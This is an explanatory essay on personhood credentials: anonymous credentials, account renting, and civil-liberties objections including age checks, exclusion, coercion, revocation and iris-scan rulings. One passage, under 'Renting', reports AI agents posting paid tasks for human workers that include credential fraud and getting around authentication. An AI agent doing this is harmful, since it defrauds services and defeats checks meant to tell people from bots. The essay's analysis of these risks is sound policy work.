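PACT avoids enrolment. A service that already has a relationship with Alice, such as a newspaper she subscribes to or her phone company, gives her browser an anonymous credential. Other sites can check that some accepted service vouches for her, without learning her name. The designers look for relationships that are scarce, meaning that it is hard or expensive to have many of them.

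Requiring a scarce relationship doesn't limit each person to one credential. Someone with three subscriptions can get three, and PACT does not check for this. Porcelli objects that these relationships cost an attacker the same as they cost an ordinary user. Each one does, but an ordinary user needs only one and has usually paid for it already, while an attacker needs thousands. The amount of protection depends on the relationship. If a year's subscription cost 50 dollars (an invented price), 10,000 fake visitors would cost 500,000 dollars, while requiring a phone number would add only a few cents per visitor, the price of a throwaway verification.

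Another difficulty is that the July 2026 draft of the underlying protocol gives each credential one nullifier per time period, the same at every site. If Alice used the credential at two sites in the same period, both would receive the same nullifier and could link her visits. To prevent that, she would have to use it at only one of them, leaving her with nothing to show the other. A nullifier that also depended on the site would solve this. The draft does let a browser prove that its user holds a valid digital ID from an issuer on an accepted list, so PACT's technology could eventually support state credentials as well.

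### Renting

None of these checks can show whether a person enrolled for their own use or for someone else's. Idena provides the best evidence of how widespread account renting can become, but it paid rewards to each account, which gave organisers a reason to collect accounts. If credentials earned no income themselves, people would rent them only where a verified account was worth paying for.

AI agents can now look for people willing to lend their credentials. Porcelli cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where agents post paid tasks for human workers, a third of them through automated channels. The tasks include credential fraud and getting around authentication, and the median payment is 25 dollars. At that price per credential, 10,000 verified accounts would cost 250,000 dollars. But the median isn't a price for lending credentials specifically, and the actual price could be lower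 because lending one may take only a minute.

The root of trust affects how easy it is to rent a credential. WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, an unofficial copy of an older World whitepaper, presents face authentication as a way to prevent people from selling their IDs. A buyer then needs the seller's face at each check, so the protection depends on how often sites require one. The Clear Human Web allows users to give tokens to their own AI assistants, and a rented token looks exactly the same as one given this way. With PACT, an attacker can buy accounts and may not need to rent anything.

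Porcelli describes two deterrents that so far exist only in theory. One is a token that reveals its owner if it is used more than a set number of times in one place. It would catch someone who repeatedly sold the same credential to users of a single site, but not someone who lent it once at each of many sites. The other gives the buyer a way to steal the seller's secret key during the transaction, which makes renting to a stranger risky. Both would need new wallet functions to work with his token system. The threat of theft would also deter only people who value their key, and many of Idena's participants gave theirs to an organiser for a share of the rewards or less.

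## Civil-liberties objections and the replies

Most civil-liberties objections concern what issuers and sites demand of people. Cryptography cannot limit those demands, though it can limit what issuers and sites learn about a holder. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, criticised the 2024 proposal itself. Much of the other relevant criticism concerns related systems. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, have written about digital IDs and online age checks, and courts and regulators have ruled on World. Only some of their arguments apply to personhood credentials.

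### From "person" to "adult"

Downes thought the proposal would probably work and would "almost certainly" be abused. He saw only a "tiny leap" from verifying that someone is a person to verifying that they are an adult, and then a citizen or a member of a political party. How easily an issuer could add such checks depends on its root of trust. A passport already contains a birth date and a nationality, so an issuer that relies on passports could add "over 18" to its credentials with little work. An issuer that relies on iris scans or vouching would have to collect new evidence.

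Governments already demand proof of age online without personhood credentials. *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2022 requiring sites with content "harmful to minors" to check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, and the majority called the checks a modest burden on adults. These laws weaken the objection that personhood credentials would be what leads to demands for more personal information. But they also mean that a site able to check that a visitor is a real person may already have a legal reason to ask for the visitor's age.

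In August 2025, Minocha and colleagues loaded the home pages of a million popular sites from Texas, Georgia and New York and searched them for known age-check providers. According to the team's summary at Georgia Tech, they found providers on more than 1,500 sites in both Texas and Georgia, which require checks, and on more than 500 in New York, which did not. Most of the New York sites appear to fall under other states' laws, so this is evidence that those laws affect users elsewhere, rather than that sites choose checks for their own reasons. Some sites also lacked checks that the law required. In Texas and Georgia, the team detected checks on fewer than 15% of the sites that label themselves as adult, though it may have missed some that appear only at login.

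The team also examined the software of Yoti, which provided the checks on over 60% of these sites. Yoti collected enough browser and device data that it could probably recognise a device again, and it passed information about users to other companies. When someone proved their age with a credit card, the payment company Stripe learned which site they were trying to enter. Yoti says it has since fixed this. These findings support Adler and colleagues' view that personhood credentials should be compared with ID checks, since a zero-knowledge credential would give these companies much less data. They also show that the software around a check can leak a lot of data, whatever the check itself reveals.

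EFF argued in *Zero Knowledge Proofs Alone Are Not a Digital ID Solution to Protecting User Privacy* (2025) that a zero-knowledge proof can hide a birth date but doesn't stop a site from asking for more than it needs, asking repeatedly or recording the visitor's IP address. These limits also apply to personhood credentials.

In a 2026 article on age checks, EFF goes further and says the proofs create a constant link back to the issuer, which could track every use. That would be true of a system that contacts the issuer each time, but not of the protocol that Alice used. EFF's criticism of the European Union's age-check app is stronger. It reports that the version available to ordinary users did not have the zero-knowledge features switched on, and that a security researcher got the app to accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. In reply to EFF's criticisms, the Age Verification Providers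 Association, the industry's trade body, blames bad implementations and recommends audits and certification. Audits would help, but users would still have to trust the auditor.

### Whether optional stays optional

The proposal's defenders say nobody would have to take part. Bailey (2024), a co-author of the proposal, calls the credentials "an optional tool for both users and platforms" in *Preserving Trust and Freedom in the Age of AI*. Adler and colleagues suggest that exclusion would be less likely if sites used the credentials for additional features and left the basic service open to everyone.

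Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst who gave feedback on the 2024 proposal, explains why a voluntary check might not stay voluntary. In *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape*, his testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026) argues that businesses rarely ask for proof of identity today because checking it is slow and expensive. Once it takes a tap on a phone, he expects demands to multiply until the United States becomes a "checkpoint society". He expects sites to give screening out AI bots as one of their reasons. Even if no law required the ID, it could become hard to live without, as credit cards have.

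Stanley was talking about digital driver's licences. His worst fear, that every site would learn its visitors' legal identities, doesn't apply to a credential without a name. But his argument about convenience applies at least as well. Users can more easily accept a check that reveals almost nothing, so a site risks losing fewer of them by requiring it.

Unverified people could come to look suspicious, as Adler and colleagues predict unverified AI agents would. The researchers acknowledge that others might discount what unverified users write or label it disinformation. They also suggest that governments might define situations in which people have a right to deal only with other real people. In those situations, a person without a credential could be shut out even though no law required them to get one.

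Legislation could prevent some of this. In its *Digital ID State Legislative Recommendations*, the ACLU (2024) drafted a rule that would stop businesses from requiring a government identity document for a sale or service. It has exceptions for legal requirements and for security in finance and medicine, and people could sue for at least $2,500 per violation. It isn't clear that a credential without a name would count as an identity document. The rule would not cover a credential issued by a company, such as a World ID.

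Adler and colleagues leave open whether services barred from demanding government ID should also be barred from demanding a government-issued personhood credential. Such limits have precedents. They note that India's Supreme Court stopped banks from requiring details of Aadhaar, the national ID system, to open an account. In *Utah Passes Nation's Strongest Digital Identity Bill*, Stanley welcomes a 2026 law that imposes on participants in Utah's digital ID system a "duty of loyalty" to the people who use it.

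### Spare identities and coercion

Many people have good reasons to keep more than one account. A teacher might use one with colleagues and another to discuss an illness. A site that allows one account per credential would make her choose between them, even though it doesn't know her name. Adler and colleagues ask whether some uses justify a right to several verified pseudonyms, but they don't answer the question.

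Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in his 2025 essay *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* that strict one-per-person IDs would push people towards a single public identity even if the cryptography worked perfectly. He also warned that cryptography can't protect a secret that a government or an employer forces someone to reveal.

The nullifier makes this kind of coercion easier. If an official asks Alice today which social networks she uses, she can leave one out. If the networks require a personhood credential, he can tell her to sign up while he watches. If a site rejects her because her credential is already in use there, he learns that she has an account. If he gets her secret key, he can compute her nullifier for any site and, with that site's records, find her account. Allowing her three accounts doesn't help, because all three nullifiers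 come from the same key.

Having several issuers gives Alice a partial defence. If she has one credential from her state and another from a vouching network, she can use the second for the sensitive account and show the official only the first. Buterin also prefers many issuers with none dominant. But this defence works only if many people have spare credentials, and spare credentials are easier to lend. A site can't allow dissidents a second identity without allowing attackers one too. That risk seems acceptable on a discussion forum, but much less so in a vote.

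### People left out

About 850 million people have no official identification, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. If credentials depended on government ID, those 850 million people could not enrol. Refugees might struggle to get or keep a credential.

People who have identity documents can still have trouble using them. EFF points out that ID-based age checks exclude people whose appearance no longer matches their documents. Oommen and Sharma (2026) examined the barriers that blind and low-vision people face when they verify their identity for government services in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*. Most schemes also assume that users have a smartphone. Surveys cited in Stanley's testimony found that about one in ten people in the United States, and more than a fifth of those over 65, don't own one.

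Adler and colleagues reply that other issuers could serve people without identity documents, and that personhood credentials might even open online services to some people who have no official digital identity. This is plausible for iris scans and vouching, which need no documents. But people must be able to get to a camera for an iris scan, and vouching works badly for newcomers who know few existing members, probably including many refugees.

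The ACLU's remedy for digital IDs is a "right to paper", meaning that people could always use a physical card instead. That works at a shop counter, but a plastic card can't produce a zero-knowledge proof, so a website would need another way to admit people, such as having moderators approve new accounts by hand. Such an alternative is most needed where people depend on the service. Adler and colleagues suggest that aid organisations could use credentials to screen out fraudulent applications, but concede that extra administrative steps tend to keep eligible people from getting help.

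Some people who could pass a check will refuse it. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined who would complete an age check. The researchers recruited 1,635 people through online advertisements for what looked like a study of R-rated film clips. Before participants could see any clips, a made-up company asked them to prove their age by a randomly chosen method. No ID or photograph left their devices.

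| Method | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a face | 51% |
| Government ID, with a promise to limit use of the data and delete it | 27% |
| Government ID, with a promise to limit use of the data | 24% |
| Government ID, no promise | 23% |
| Government ID plus a live check | 18% |

The differences between the three versions with and without promises were not statistically significant. This is bad news for a scheme whose main selling point is privacy, because most users can't check a zero-knowledge proof and would have to trust it like any other promise. Still, the participants were dealing with an unknown company and had little to gain. People might be more willing to show an ID once to get a personhood credential, perhaps at an office that already has their details, but the experiment didn't test that.

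### Refusing, revoking and inventing people

Issuers can refuse to certify people, and Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could suppress dissent by limiting who gets a credential. Citing a 2023 essay by Buterin, they add that if the scheme needs special hardware, the government could keep that hardware out of the country or take control of it.

The ACLU warns that governments could also revoke digital IDs. It wants the law to forbid a remote "kill switch", because an official who can cancel someone's ID could cut them off from every service that requires one. In an article on revocation, the ACLU calls this the power to "un-person someone". The Georgia Tech team gives a similar warning about digital driver's licences, even though it considers the zero-knowledge version of these licences better for privacy than today's age checks.

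A personhood credential can offer some protection against a vindictive official. If the issuer follows the storage rule and keeps no record of which key belongs to Alice, it can't pick out hers to cancel, though the missing record also makes a lost phone hard to deal with. Expiry undoes much of this protection, because the issuer may have to check who Alice is when she renews, and it can then turn her away. Most US states require people to renew a physical licence only every six to eight years, according to the ACLU. Shorter validity periods limit the harm from lost and stolen credentials, but they also give the issuer more chances to refuse renewal.

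Alice could then try another issuer, provided that the sites she uses accept it. Sites decide which issuers to accept, and issuers may decide which sites to serve. Adler and colleagues mention that private services in India must apply to the government to use Aadhaar to identify people. They recognise that both choices might serve private interests, and call for audits, transparency and democratic oversight. A government that controls the courts and the main platforms could ignore these safeguards.

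Sites gain power too, because their bans become harder to evade. That helps against scammers, but it would also let a dominant platform permanently exclude someone for an unpopular opinion. Stanley's standard for digital IDs would rule out this mechanism. He wants a shop to be unable to tell that today's customer also came last week, but nullifiers are designed to let a site recognise a returning holder. Porcelli's single-use tokens come closer to his standard, but sites couldn't use them to enforce permanent bans.

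An issuer might also create fraudulent credentials for its own purposes, as Adler and colleagues note. A government that runs influence operations could give its sockpuppets valid credentials, and sites could not tell them from real citizens because the design hides any information that would distinguish them. If the list of valid keys were public, outsiders could at least compare its length with the population. That would reveal ten million fake credentials in a small country, but not ten thousand in a large one. Sites could stop accepting credentials from an issuer they distrusted, but its honest holders would also lose access.

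### Iris scans and consent

World has faced the most direct legal tests. Adler and colleagues note that governments in several countries restricted its data collection and later lifted some of the restrictions.

In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data in Spain for up to three months. The agency had received complaints that the company gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. A Spanish court refused to suspend the order.

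In December 2024 the data protection authority in Bavaria, where World has its European base, ordered the company to let users delete their data in a way that complied with EU law. It also required explicit consent for some processing and the deletion of some data collected earlier. World appealed, arguing that its newer system of split iris codes makes the data anonymous, and asked the courts to clarify what counts as anonymous under EU law.

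In May 2025, Kenya's High Court went further and ordered World to delete, within seven days, the biometric data it had gathered in Kenya, because the company had not adequately assessed the privacy risks and had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency.

World can answer the Kenyan objection to payment simply by no longer paying people to enrol. The Bavarian order on deletion raises a harder problem for any such scheme. If World erases Alice's iris code while her credential still works, she can enrol again and get a second credential, but if it keeps the code, she can't fully withdraw. Adler and colleagues propose a "right to be forgotten" for people who have lost trust in an issuer. As a compromise, the issuer could erase the record only after the old credential expires. Alice would then never have two valid credentials, but she would have to wait for the deletion, and if she enrolled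 again, her new key would free her from any old bans.

Users don't necessarily share the critics' dislike of biometrics. Ide and Sharma (2025), in a study also titled *Personhood Credentials*, reviewed existing verification systems and then interviewed 23 people online, partly through design exercises. Participants were wary of the credentials, partly because a new technology carries unknown risks. Their preferences depended on the data required, the issuer and the type of service, such as finance, health or government. Yet their design ideas included periodic biometric checks, credentials that expire and government supervision of issuing. These measures would make credentials harder to lend, but would also give issuers more of the control that the ACLU fears. With only 23 interviews, the study can't show how common these views are.

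### The authors' interests

Two of the proposal's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose products make fake accounts more convincing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which sells the kind of product the paper argues for. The paper discloses Altman's two roles in a footnote, alongside a statement that it endorses no system, and its acknowledgments thank a Tools for Humanity employee for contributing to the ideas.

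Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, but the proposal doesn't read like an advertisement for World. It argues against a single worldwide issuer, uses state tax numbers as its leading example of a root of trust, and warns that cryptocurrency tokens can complicate relations between issuers and holders. It declines to assess whether World or any other existing system meets its two requirements, which avoids criticism of World as well as praise. The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the paper's claims of urgency than its cryptography, which anyone with the expertise can check.
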